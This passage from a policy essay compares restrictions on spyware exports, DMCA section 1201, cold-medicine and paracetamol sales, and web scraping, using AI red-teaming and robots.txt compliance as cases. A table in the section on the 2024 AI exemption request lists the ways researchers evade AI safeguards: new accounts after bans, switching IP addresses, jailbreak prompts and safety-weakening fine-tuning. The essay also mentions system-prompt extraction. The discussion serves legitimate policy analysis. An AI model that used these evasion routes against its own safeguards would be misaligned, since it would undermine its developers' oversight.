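Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who advised the American delegation, welcomed the changes as fixing the problems the industry had raised. Hinck was less sure, because the broad definition might still cover a legitimate tool that its users needed for another purpose.

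### The final American rule

The United States adopted the amended control in October 2021 and added an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. According to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), the exception lets companies send controlled items to most countries without a licence. It does not cover government bodies in a long list of countries, or private customers in a shorter list that includes China and Russia. Some private customers in the shorter list still qualify, as does work there on disclosing flaws or responding to incidents. The exception also does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a system without the owner's permission. The exception thus made a restriction on a tool depend largely on who receives the tool and what they do with it.

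Lawyers and officials disagreed about how much relief the new exception gave. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) called it "highly fact-specific" and useful for only a narrow subset of exports. The Bureau's final rule, in the Federal Register (2022), reported that companies made 980 shipments in 2020 in product categories that already existed, and that 120 of them, or about 12 per cent, went to countries where the exception would not apply. The Bureau had no such records for the categories it had just created, which include the software for operating intrusion tools, so the figure is of little use for judging the products most in dispute.

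Only 12 people or organisations commented on the 2021 version. Some asked the Bureau to widen the research exemptions, because researchers also share information about attacks when nobody is repairing a particular flaw. The Bureau declined, saying that much of this activity needed no licence. One company warned that having to check whether a foreign researcher worked for a government would discourage collaboration with "bug bounty hunters", freelancers whom companies pay for each flaw they find. The Bureau accepted that exporters would sometimes have to check but thought the security benefit justified it. It estimated the yearly cost of compliance at $2,520. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, but nobody supplied an alternative figure.

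The control took effect in the United States in March 2022, more than eight years after the Wassenaar members agreed to it. In the European Union it had been in force since the end of 2014. Because the United States tried to control too much in 2015, it lost nearly seven years in which it could have been restricting actual spyware consoles.

### Whether the spyware trade shrank

There is no reliable count of spyware sales before and after 2013, partly because buyers and sellers keep them secret, but the available evidence suggests that the trade continued. Hinck reported in early 2018 that further revelations of European companies selling surveillance software to Middle Eastern dictators had prompted the EU to reconsider its export law. Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, later found that at least 74 governments had bought commercial spyware or phone-searching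 technology between 2011 and 2023. Their total covers the whole period, so it doesn't show whether purchases rose or fell.

Critics of the control predicted that buyers would turn to suppliers outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Cipher Brief's list of such suppliers includes Israel and, mistakenly, Russia, which is a member. Israeli law automatically adopts the Wassenaar lists, so Israeli companies did need licences. But the government substantially loosened its requirements in 2016, and the Israeli company NSO Group later became the best-known spyware seller in the world. Sales moved to outside suppliers more because governments were willing to license them than because the rules had a gap.

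The control did affect some companies. Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, so the company had to seek approval for individual sales outside the EU. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. In November 2021 the United States acted against NSO Group differently, by adding it to a list of foreign companies to which Americans may not export without permission. That list does not depend on a definition of intrusion software, and it puts no burden on university laboratories.

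### Digital locks and section 1201

Section 1201 of the DMCA was written when film and music companies were beginning to sell digital copies and feared that customers would copy them endlessly. It forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD, and separately forbids supplying tools for doing so. Because almost all software is copyrighted, the ban also applied to people who wanted to examine the software in a car or a voting machine and had no interest in piracy.

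Congress wrote exceptions for encryption research and security testing into the original Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), but attached strict conditions. Encryption researchers had to try to get permission first, and security testers needed authorisation from the computer's owner. In 2001 a recording industry body warned Edward Felten of Princeton University that he risked liability under the DMCA if he presented a paper on defeating the industry's music-protection schemes, which it had publicly challenged people to break. His team withdrew the paper from one conference, went to court, and presented it at another a few months later.

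The law also allows temporary exemptions for particular kinds of work, which anyone can request every three years. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office, makes a recommendation, and the Librarian of Congress decides. The US Copyright Office (2024) requires proof, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the ban is hampering lawful uses or is likely to do so in the next three years. In 2015 researchers won a general exemption for good-faith security testing of consumer devices, vehicles and some medical devices, and in 2018 the Librarian removed the limit on which types of device it covered. The researcher must have acquired the device lawfully or have permission from the owner or operator of the system. An exemption covers only the act of circumvention, so supplying other people with a tool can still break the law. NTIA (2024), the Commerce Department's telecommunications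 agency, suggested that the Copyright Office and the Librarian may lack the power to change that.

### The 2024 request to exempt AI research

In the round that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. HackerOne (which runs bug bounty programmes), the Hacking Policy Council (an industry group) and OpenPolicy backed him and asked that the exemption also cover research into "trustworthiness", including discrimination, synthetic sexual imagery and other harmful output. They said the existing security exemption might not protect someone who coaxes a model into racist answers, because a racist answer is not obviously a security flaw. Researchers from MIT, Princeton and Stanford joined them, and the Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote in support of such research.

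Most of the opponents were from outside the AI industry. They included an app developers' association, the licensors of DVD and Blu-ray encryption, and groups representing film, music, games and news companies. The DVD and Blu-ray licensors feared that an exemption for any computer running AI would soon cover disc players, because manufacturers were adding AI to them.

In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian agreed. Perlmutter accepted that the research was valuable and probably lawful under copyright. But the evidence concerned hosted systems such as ChatGPT, which run on the company's computers. She reviewed the three barriers the researchers had described and concluded that section 1201 did not cause them.

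| Barrier | How researchers get past it | Why the Register thought section 1201 did not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Account requirements | Open a new account after a ban, or borrow a colleague's | Most district courts have held that using valid login details is not circumvention, even without authorisation |
| Limits on the number of requests | Wait between requests, or switch internet addresses | Waiting is closer to obeying the limit, and switching addresses does not defeat an effective access control |
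| Safeguards against harmful answers | Write "jailbreak" prompts that trick the model | Almost any other prompt gets an answer, so the safeguards do not control access, and the system handles a jailbreak like any other prompt |

She gave a similar answer on fine-tuning, noting that customers can weaken a model's safety training by accident. She found that the real obstacle was each company's control over its own service through terms of service and account bans, which no copyright exemption could change. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that a lawyer for the Office told reporters the refusal was not a comment on the merits of the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

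NTIA agreed with most of this, but thought that tricking a model into revealing its system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives it, could count as circumvention. It also believed the researchers who said that fear of section 1201 was discouraging them, and recommended granting the exemption if the law applied at all. The Register wanted examples of research abandoned for this reason, and the petitioners had none. She also worried that an unnecessary exemption would imply that anyone it didn't cover was breaking the law.

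The outcome was better for researchers than a plain refusal because they now have a detailed official opinion that jailbreaking a chatbot probably does not violate section 1201. NTIA had asked for such an opinion as a second-best result. But the opinion doesn't bind courts, and it gives no protection against claims for breach of contract or under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the anti-hacking law that Ohm criticised.

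Petitions for the next round were due in August 2026, and in October the Office sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. It intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair, so the security research exemption should continue until 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office's overview page, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), gives the subject of only one class, software repair, so it doesn't show whether anyone has again requested an exemption for AI research. In 2024 the Register invited researchers to return if they could show that section 1201 was causing their difficulties, and said that Congress might wish to act.

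### Terms of service and the proposed safe harbour

If contracts are the barrier, companies could remove it themselves by promising to protect people who red-team their systems in good faith. Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave. Shayne Longpre, then a doctoral student at MIT, and some 20 colleagues proposed such a promise, called a safe harbour, in the March 2024 paper *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting independent evaluation of this kind.

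Longpre and his co-authors asked companies for two promises. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue researchers who follow the company's rules for reporting flaws and take care not to cause harm. A technical safe harbour would protect those researchers from account suspension. They wanted both because a researcher protected from lawsuits still cannot test a model after losing access to it. Companies could let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers, or give researchers an independent appeal after a suspension.

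The Register examined the best-documented cases of account bans and found little evidence that they deter people. One team testing jailbreaks on several chatbots left Ernie, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, out of its main experiments partly because repeated attempts led to account suspensions. It still ran a smaller test on Ernie, and it reported no trouble testing chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. The artist Reid Southen lost his Midjourney account, two replacements and his subscription fees while showing that the image generator reproduced film stills, but he finished the project. The Register also pointed to several published studies of hosted models that reported no interference.

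Published studies are a poor guide to deterrence, though, because researchers who give up publish nothing. Researchers' choice of models to test is a better clue. Longpre and his co-authors observed that independent testing was concentrated on Meta's models, which people could download and attack on their own computers without risking the loss of an account. This suggests that AI safety researchers had been avoiding some of the most widely used systems. Convenience and cost may explain part of the pattern, since a downloaded model is free to query and doesn't change without notice.

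AI companies have reasonable grounds for caution, because they can't infer intent from a test prompt any better than from other requests, and anyone who loses an account can claim to have been doing research. The Register also raised the cost of large-scale testing, which runs on the company's computers. Companies that had to tolerate it might find it harder to offer cheap or free services. Requiring researchers to identify themselves in advance would address much of the first problem, but it gives the company a say in who may criticise it. A university or a public body could vet researchers instead, as British law allows for testers of image models. A cap on free usage would deal with most of the cost.

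A safe harbour protects researchers from punishment, but it does not oblige companies to keep old models running or to share technical information. The academic researchers told the Copyright Office that companies withdraw or alter models while people are still testing them, and sometimes withhold technical details that they used to provide.

Some developers have made limited allowances for outside safety research. OpenAI widened its promise not to sue to cover research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal, and the Canadian developer Cohere allowed stress testing if the tester reported the results properly. In August 2024 Anthropic began paying invited outsiders up to $15,000 for finding techniques that defeated its safeguards across many topics. In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research that its clients can adopt. These arrangements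 are voluntary, and invitation-only programmes do little to help researchers whose findings would most embarrass the company.

Longpre and a larger group followed up in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, on what happens after someone finds a flaw. Software security has long had standard reports and organisations that pass them to every affected company. AI had little of this, even though a prompt that defeats one company's model often works on another's. The paper called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that offer legal protection and cover more than security flaws, and a central body to distribute reports among developers. Without such a body, a good-faith tester who finds a flaw in five companies' models may have to deal with five sets of terms, and one of the companies may ban the tester's account.

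### Early exceptions and late ones

Including a research exception in a law from the start does not guarantee that it will work. Both of these laws had one, and it failed because it did not fit the way researchers worked.

| Rule | Original research exception | What it missed | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1201, 1998 | Encryption research and security testing, on strict conditions | Much testing without the maker's cooperation | General security research exemption, 2015 |
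| Wassenaar control, 2013 | Published material and basic research | Confidential work and private reports to manufacturers | Exemptions for disclosure and incident response, 2017 |
| US version of the control, 2021 | The 2017 exemptions and a broad licence exception | Some sharing not tied to a particular flaw or attack | Clarifications only, 2022 |

The American export rule offers the closest comparison between two drafts of one restriction. The 2015 draft, which lacked a workable research exception, drew more than 260 comments and was never adopted. Officials wrote the 2021 version after years of discussion with the security industry, and it drew 12 comments and stayed in force. This contrast exaggerates the effect of the exception, because the 2021 rule also covered fewer products and had a shorter comment period. But the 2015 complaints were largely about research and defensive work,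 and the 2017 changes addressed many of them.

Fixing the exceptions for security research took four years under the Wassenaar Arrangement and 17 under Section 1201. Wassenaar members decide by consensus, so the United States needed 40 other governments to agree to change a few phrases, and its first attempt failed. Exemptions to Section 1201 can be added every three years without a vote in Congress, but researchers have to prove that the law harms their work, which is hard if its main effect is to keep people from starting. Each exemption also expires unless someone petitions to renew it.

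Consent is the hardest condition to get right. The companies that would permit outside testing are often not the ones that most need it, and the Register remarked that an exemption limited to researchers with the AI provider's authorisation would be pointless. Yet she had "significant reservations" about dropping the condition. Her earlier exemptions mostly concerned things people had lawfully bought, such as cars and phones, which researchers can take apart at home at no cost to the manufacturer. A hosted AI model runs only on its developer's machines, so every test uses the developer's property at the developer's expense.

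## Limits on cold medicine and painkiller packs

Limits on everyday medicines are easier to judge than limits on encryption or spyware because hospitals, police forces and coroners record the harm. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies could count the messages that weak encryption exposed, and spyware sellers keep their sales secret. The United States restricted the chemicals used to make methamphetamine, an addictive stimulant, and later the cold medicines that contain them. In 1998 the United Kingdom cut the size of the packs of the painkiller paracetamol (acetaminophen) that shops could sell, to reduce overdose deaths. Nearly everyone who buys these medicines has a cold or a headache, but shops had to apply the limits to every customer.

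### The 1995 action against chemical suppliers

Most ways of making methamphetamine start from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which drug companies put in cold remedies. Small laboratories can do the later steps, but making the precursors takes a large industrial plant. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable* reported that only nine factories in the world made them. The US government therefore had a better chokepoint than it had with encryption.

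In mid-1995 the US government shut down a company diverting precursors to illegal laboratories. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, tracked what happened next in California, using records of drug prices and purity, hospital and treatment admissions, arrests, and drug tests of arrested people.

| Measure | Change after the action | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its old level within 4 months |
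| Purity | Fell from 90 to 20 per cent | Near its old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50 per cent | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell 35 per cent | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50 per cent | Near their old level within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among arrested people fell by 55 per cent. Hospital admissions involving cannabis, heroin and cocaine did not change, so a general shift in how hospitals recorded drug use is an unlikely explanation. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

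There is some doubt about the cause because a federal law tightening the sale of precursors also took effect in 1995, and other researchers credit it with a 48 per cent fall in California's admissions. *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025), a review of 26 studies, lists the law and the closure as separate successes, so it may have counted one shortage twice. The distinction matters for policy because closing a criminal supplier barely affects lawful buyers, while a law on sales affects all of them.

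Eighteen months of partial relief is still worth having. If hospital admissions halved and then recovered steadily over that time, the action prevented about as many as California would normally have had in four and a half months. Dobkin and Nicosia, quoted in Shostack's *It's hard to change a market*, attributed the success to the highly concentrated supply of ingredients. They thought it would be hard to repeat with drugs whose ingredients come from many places. Even with methamphetamine, the success didn't last, because producers found other suppliers and methods.

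### Cold medicine behind the counter

Each new federal limit on bulk chemicals encouraged producers to switch to whatever was still unregulated. By the early 2000s, many people running small American laboratories were buying cold tablets from ordinary shops. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited how much of these medicines one customer could buy and made shops keep them behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Most of these states also required customers to show identification, and 24 required shops to keep a logbook of buyers. A federal law imposed similar rules nationwide in 2006.

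Because states introduced limits at different times, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014), in *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?*, could compare states that already had limits with those that did not. They estimated that the laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 per cent, or about five a month in a state where police had been finding fourteen. This estimate excludes the decline already under way across the country. Police don't find every laboratory, but the logbooks probably helped them find a larger share, so the true fall was probably larger than 36 per cent.

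The number of small laboratories, those that could make less than eight ounces in a batch, fell sharply. The estimated fall among larger laboratories was smaller, at 22 per cent, and could have been due to chance. Dobkin and colleagues estimated that production capacity within a state fell by about 26 per cent.

They found no matching fall in methamphetamine use. The share of workers who failed a drug test stayed the same, and the data could rule out a change of more than a tenth in either direction. Tests on hospital patients and arrests for possession or sale showed no clear change either. People could have used less of the drug and still failed a urine test, which detects methamphetamine for three to five days. Halving the amount someone takes shortens that period by only 9 to 12 hours. But scarcity should also have raised prices, and the average price of $49 a gram moved by less than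 $3.

Imports are the likely explanation. The Drug Enforcement Administration estimated that smaller domestic laboratories supplied only 35 per cent of the methamphetamine Americans used in 2004. Dobkin and colleagues cite another estimate that the share from large laboratories, mainly in Mexico, fell from 80 to 65 per cent just before the state laws and then returned to 80. Seizures at the south-western border rose by 19 per cent between 2004 and 2006.

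Freylejer and Orr (2023), in *Import substitution in illicit methamphetamine markets*, also found a partial shift to Mexican supply. According to the figures Giommoni and colleagues take from this study, the laws raised the cost of making the drug in the United States by 114 to 190 per cent. Prices rose by 30 to 35 per cent near the Mexican border and by 40 to 55 per cent in the areas farthest from it. Imports cancelled 62 to 83 per cent of the price rise that would otherwise have occurred. The two studies differ on whether buyers paid more, and both could be wrong by a wide margin because prices on an illegal market are hard to measure. Both found that imports replaced most of the lost production.

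Whether the laws succeeded depends on which harm is counted. Methamphetamine laboratories leave toxic waste and sometimes catch fire, so having fewer of them made American neighbourhoods safer even if drug use did not fall. Some of that danger probably moved to Mexico with the production, since police there seized 35 per cent more laboratories in 2006 than in 2004. In the formula for harm averted, d was close to 1 for drug use and much lower for fires and contaminated houses in the United States.

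#### Group buying and prescriptions

The retail limits also became less effective over time. According to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *GAO study and consumer polls find conflicting results in limiting pseudoephedrine access*, Congress's audit office found that the number of laboratories fell steeply in the mid-2000s, then began to rise again. It rose partly because people in groups each bought a legal amount and pooled their purchases. A Californian drug enforcement official told KPBS (2011), a public broadcaster, that some organisations had employed more than 100 people across several states to do this all day.

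Mississippi responded in 2010 by requiring a prescription for the medicine. Seizures of methamphetamine laboratories there fell by between 50 and 77 per cent, depending on the study, but Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found no effect on the drug's price and doubted that the rule would do much to reduce its use. People with colds now needed a doctor's approval to get the medicine. Dobkin and colleagues noted that nobody had fully measured how much even the milder limits burdened shops and their customers.

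The wider evidence favours acting early in the supply chain. Giommoni and colleagues judged 14 of 37 precursor controls effective: 5 of 10 wholesale controls, both closures of criminal suppliers, but only 7 of 25 retail controls. The successful retail controls in North America mostly reduced the number of small laboratories and had little effect on price or purity.

Some limits changed who ran the methamphetamine trade. Petruželka and Barták (2020), in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, found that arrests and poisonings did not fall after the Czech Republic tightened its retail rules in 2009, but that organised crime and foreign groups took a larger part in a market that small local producers had dominated.

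The review's most durable result is for cocaine. After the United States restricted one processing chemical in 2006, the share of Americans who had used cocaine in the past year fell by 32 per cent, with little sign of recovery seven or eight years later. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that cocaine producers have fewer alternative chemicals and cannot easily move. They also want the finding checked in other countries, because all countries get their cocaine from South America and a real shortage should have appeared in more than one.

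### Paracetamol packs in Britain

From September 1998, British law limited the number of paracetamol tablets in a pack, with a lower limit for supermarkets and other general shops than for pharmacies. The government put similar limits on aspirin so that people would not switch to it. It acted because deaths and liver damage from paracetamol were rising, and because many overdose survivors told researchers that they had acted on impulse, with medicine already in the house.

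Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2013), in *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths*, used data from England and Wales for 1993 to 2009 to compare deaths after the law with a projection of the earlier trend. Deaths that coroners recorded as suicide or of undetermined intent were 43 per cent below the projection, or 765 fewer over eleven and a quarter years. A more cautious estimate, which assumed that deaths would have stopped rising anyway, put the reduction at 35 per cent. The number of people coming to hospital after an overdose did not decline, which suggests that the law mainly made overdoses less severe.

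Other researchers doubted that the law caused the fall in deaths. Morgan and colleagues (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, reported that average deaths fell from 212 a year in the six years before the law to 154 in the six years after. They compared this fall with trends in other fatal poisonings and found little evidence that the law caused it. Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, wrote that readers could be forgiven for being puzzled by this conclusion. Gunnell later joined Hawton's study, so he was not a neutral observer. Researchers in Scotland found no effect on deaths.

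Hawton and colleagues answered part of the objection. Deaths from other drugs also fell after 1998, by 25 per cent, but they did not drop suddenly when the law took effect, as paracetamol deaths did. Allowing for the fall in other drug deaths barely changed the result. The sudden drop is less certain than the overall decline. Manufacturers had begun to change their packs in January 1998, and when the researchers used that date as the starting point, the sudden drop disappeared, although the reduction over the whole period remained.

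A sceptic could assume that paracetamol deaths would have fallen by the same 25 per cent as the others without the law, in which case it prevented about 320 deaths over the period instead of 765. That rough figure still implies a substantial benefit from a rule that means an occasional extra trip to the shop for most customers.

There is little sign that many people switched to other methods. Total suicides were also declining, though Hawton and colleagues could not measure substitution directly. An earlier study by Hawton's group, *UK legislation on analgesic packs* (2004), found that overdoses of another common painkiller increased after the law, with little or no effect on deaths. Some displacement therefore occurred, but to a less dangerous drug.

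Australia has recently reduced its paracetamol pack sizes. *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes* (2026), which draws on hospital records from New South Wales, supports the change as protection against impulsive self-harm. Its researchers don't expect smaller packs to stop people from harming themselves again, and recommend better care after a first admission.

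### How often crime moves elsewhere

Critics of restrictions often say that offenders will go somewhere else or use something else, which criminologists call displacement. Criminologists have tested this claim on situational crime prevention, meaning measures such as locks, lighting and cameras that make a crime harder to commit in a particular setting. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations that looked for displacement or made it possible to look for it. These contained 574 observations, because one evaluation might check several places or kinds of crime.

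They found signs of displacement in 26 per cent of the observations. In 27 per cent, crime also fell beyond the area or target that the measure covered, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. One explanation is that offenders don't know exactly where a measure stops. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an American body that collects such evaluations, notes in its summary of the evidence that where displacement did occur, it was usually smaller than the reduction in crime.

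These figures show that displacement is not always complete, but they don't predict the effect of any particular rule. The reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, a looser test than measuring how much crime had moved, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises readers to treat the numbers as a general guide. More than half of the over 200 evaluations in its collection did not examine displacement. Researchers evaluating new locks on one estate may check the next estate, but they can hardly detect a burglar who has taken up fraud. Most of these studies would also miss displacement to another country, as with methamphetamine.

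### When a small obstacle is enough

Friction makes an act slower or less convenient without making it impossible. The limits on medicine all relied on friction, but their results differed greatly.

| | Chemical supplier, 1995 | Cold medicine, 2004–2006 | Paracetamol packs, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Other suppliers and methods, after a delay | Mexican methamphetamine, already on sale | More packs, or other means |
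| Organised suppliers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Profit in getting round the limit | High | High | None |
| Harmful act | Planned | Planned | Often impulsive |
| Effect on the main harm | Large but brief | Fewer laboratories, little change in use | Probably lasting |

The paracetamol case differs from the other two in almost every row of the table, so the comparison cannot show which feature matters most. The evidence on crime helps a little, because situational measures usually did not displace crime even though they often target burglary and theft, which people commit for money and sometimes plan. Profit and planning therefore do not guarantee that a restriction will fail.

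Organised supply seems to weaken restrictions more than individuals' own workarounds do. A burglar facing a better lock has to find another way in by himself, and a person in distress faces the pack limit alone, perhaps for only a few hours. When the cold medicine laws closed a local laboratory, methamphetamine users didn't have to find a substitute because an importer replaced the supply for thousands of them. The 1995 action worked for a time because the importers and the local producers depended on the same few sources and had no replacement ready.

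The effect of a restriction also depends on the substitutes. Methamphetamine producers eventually found good substitutes for ephedrine, whereas the painkiller that some people in Britain switched to caused fewer deaths. A restriction can still reduce harm when many people switch, if they switch to something safer.

### Software and the cost of copying

Some of this applies to downloadable software, because popular hosting sites are a chokepoint for casual users, as pharmacies were for small laboratories. A service that runs on a company's own computers is even more like a pharmacy counter, because the company handles every request and can keep records and limit quantities. The company can also expect some customers to use many accounts, the equivalent of group buying.

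The largest difference is that programs can be copied. Producers used up the cold tablets in each batch, so the buying groups had to go back to the shops, and the law hindered them every time. A downloaded program is never used up, and a single upload can supply everyone else. The British pack limit worked largely by reducing the number of painkillers people had at home, but no similar limit is possible on a file someone has already saved.

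The lack of profit that helped the paracetamol law also offers less protection to restrictions on software. Nobody had a reason to set up a business supplying large packs of painkillers, but programmers often share software for free, out of conviction or for pleasure. Files can cross borders without a lorry or a courier. Researchers learned from border seizures where methamphetamine production had gone, but they would have far less evidence of where people had moved a forbidden program.

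Hardware is the exception, since nobody can copy a computer chip over the internet. The most capable AI models need expensive chips to run, and few companies make them, so restricting chips is more like the 1995 action against precursor suppliers than restricting files is. Toner's point about falling costs would still apply, so a chip restriction would become less effective over time.

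## Blocking and banning web scraping

A website sends a copy of a page to everyone who reads it, so an owner who publishes a page cannot control every copy. Scrapers are programs that collect these copies. In 1993 an MIT student wrote the first known crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, to measure how fast the web was growing (Kim, Bock and colleagues, *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, 2025). For years most owners tolerated crawlers because search engines sent them readers. AI companies copy on a larger scale, and a chatbot that summarises an article gives people less reason to visit the site that published it.

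Critics of scraping have at least five harms in mind, and scraping plays a different part in each.

| Harm | What scraping contributes | A rule aimed at the harm itself |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying strangers by their faces | The photographs in the database | A ban on building such databases |
| Loss of privacy | Scattered or deleted posts, gathered in one place | Limits on the personal data a company may hold |
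| Unpaid use of creative work | Training material | Copyright law and licences |
| Abusive images in training sets | The images, mixed in with everything else | Checks against lists of known abuse images |
| Overloaded servers | The requests, which are the harm | A cap on requests |

Server overload is the only one of the five harms caused by the copying itself. The other four depend on what someone does with the copies, so a block helps only if it keeps material from people who would misuse it, and it cannot retrieve copies they already have.

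Abusive images are the clearest case for a more direct remedy. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse among those listed in LAION-5B, a public index of over five billion web images that developers used to train image generators. LAION, the German non-profit behind the index, withdrew it and published a cleaned version in August 2024. The researchers could check the index because it was public, but outsiders cannot check a company's private collection of scraped images, which may also contain such images.

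### Robots.txt and its spread

Since 1994 site owners have used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages they may read. An owner might let Google's search crawler read every page, exclude GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, and ask all other crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages. Compliance is voluntary. American courts have treated the file as a request, as the lawyer Jo Levy explains in Financier Worldwide's *Data scraping, AI and the battle for the open web* (2025). The file carries more weight in the European Union, where AI developers who sign the code of practice under the AI Act promise to obey it.

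*Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and several dozen colleagues, is the standard history of these restrictions. It examined 14,000 websites that AI developers often scrape. The share of sites that fully barred AI scrapers rose from about 1 per cent in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7 per cent a year later, according to 404 Media's *The Backlash Against AI Scraping Is Real and Measurable*. Among the most important and actively maintained sites, 28 per cent had added restrictions.

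The share of sites barring AI crawlers then rose more slowly. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, Internet Measurement Conference, 2025) tracked 40,455 consistently popular sites from October 2022 to October 2024. By the end, 12 to 14 per cent of the very largest fully barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 8 to 10 per cent of the rest. Among the largest sites the share had levelled off and even dipped, partly because some publishers had sold licences to AI companies and let their crawlers back in.

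Artists have much less control. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 of them and found that 97 per cent wanted some way to block AI crawlers, but 59 per cent had never heard of robots.txt. The researchers also looked at 1,182 artists' websites. More than three-quarters used one of eight hosting companies, and only one of those, the paid version of Wix, let customers edit the file. None of the Wix customers had done so. Squarespace let customers refuse AI crawlers with a single button, and 17 per cent of the artists there had used it. Of the 169 surveyed artists who had taken some action against AI, 71 per cent used Glaze, a program that alters an image slightly to make the artist's style harder for a model to imitate. Unlike a rule against scraping, Glaze still works after someone has copied the picture.

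### Which crawlers obey

Liu and colleagues set up two websites with robots.txt files that barred AI crawlers, and recorded every visit from September 2024 to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted, and seven of them obeyed, including crawlers from Anthropic, Amazon, Apple, Meta and OpenAI. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file and copied the pages anyway. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when someone asks ChatGPT about them, visited once without reading the file, although it obeyed when the researchers asked ChatGPT to visit. Of 23 crawlers that outside companies ran for add-on apps in ChatGPT's store, one obeyed and twenty never opened the file.

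Kim and colleagues at Duke University ran a larger experiment in early 2025. They posted four versions of robots.txt on a busy university website, each for two weeks. The first barred almost nothing, the second asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, the third restricted them to one part of the site, and the fourth told them to stay out. At the university's request, eight crawlers, mostly from search engines, were exempt from the two strictest versions. The table gives the percentage of requests that complied.

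| Type of crawler | Wait 30 seconds | Keep to one part | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training-data scrapers | 56 | 35 | 77 |
| AI assistants | 91 | 13 | 100 |
| AI search crawlers | 90 | 67 | 35 |
| Headless browsers (browsers that a program operates) | 4 | 28 | 1 |
| Average, all types | 62 | 31 | 26 |

Kim and colleagues found that, on average, crawlers obey strict rules less often than mild ones, but the best-known AI companies do not fit this pattern. OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot complied completely when told to stay out, and less well when told to slow down. Apple's crawler complied with the full ban only 4 per cent of the time, even though Apple promises to respect robots.txt and its crawler had obeyed in the other study. Apple was probably following its published policy, which is to obey the instructions for Google's crawler where a file mentions that crawler and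 not Apple's, and Google was exempt from the ban.

The percentages are rough in other ways too. For the full ban, the researchers measured compliance as the share of a crawler's requests that went to robots.txt itself, and they left out crawlers that made fewer than five visits under any version. A crawler that complied by staying away could therefore drop out of the results, which would understate compliance. The 30-second figures overstate it, since many crawlers were already that slow. The experiment also measured only crawlers that give a recognisable name, which excludes those whose operators have the most to hide. Total visits to the site hardly changed, from 113,601 under the ordinary file to 113,060 under the full ban, though these totals probably include people.

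During the full ban, 15 of 47 crawlers did not open the robots.txt file. Fewer than 40 per cent of AI assistants and AI search crawlers reopened a site's file within a week, so stricter rules may take a long time to have any effect.

Other crawlers give false names. A crawler's name is only text that its operator chooses, so an impostor calling itself Googlebot gets whatever access Google has. Kim and colleagues found 18 well-known crawler names on requests from networks where those crawlers did not belong. Such requests were rare (33 of the 9,103 visits under Googlebot's name, for example), but the university had filtered out many impostors before the researchers saw the data.

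### Blocking at the server

Site owners can also refuse to send the page. Their server, or a security company that handles their traffic, checks a visitor's name, IP address and behaviour and may return an error, a puzzle or fake pages. Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular sites as an ordinary browser and then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. At least 1,433 sites (14 per cent) blocked the crawlers. Only 35 of those sites also named the crawlers in robots.txt, so studies that count only robots.txt files miss much of the blocking.

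Blocking a crawler at the server is firmer than asking it to stay away, but no more precise. Google uses the same crawler for search and for collecting AI training data, so a site that blocks it disappears from Google's results. To stay in the results but refuse AI training, the site's owner has to add a special line to robots.txt and trust Google to honour it.

Cloudflare, which delivers pages for about a fifth of all websites, is the nearest thing to a chokepoint. Liu and colleagues found that in October 2024 only 5.7 per cent of its popular customers whose settings they could determine had switched on its AI-blocking option. The next year Cloudflare introduced a tool that blocks chosen crawlers unless they pay for each visit. Levy reports in Financier Worldwide that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wants people to keep reading for free while bots pay heavily.

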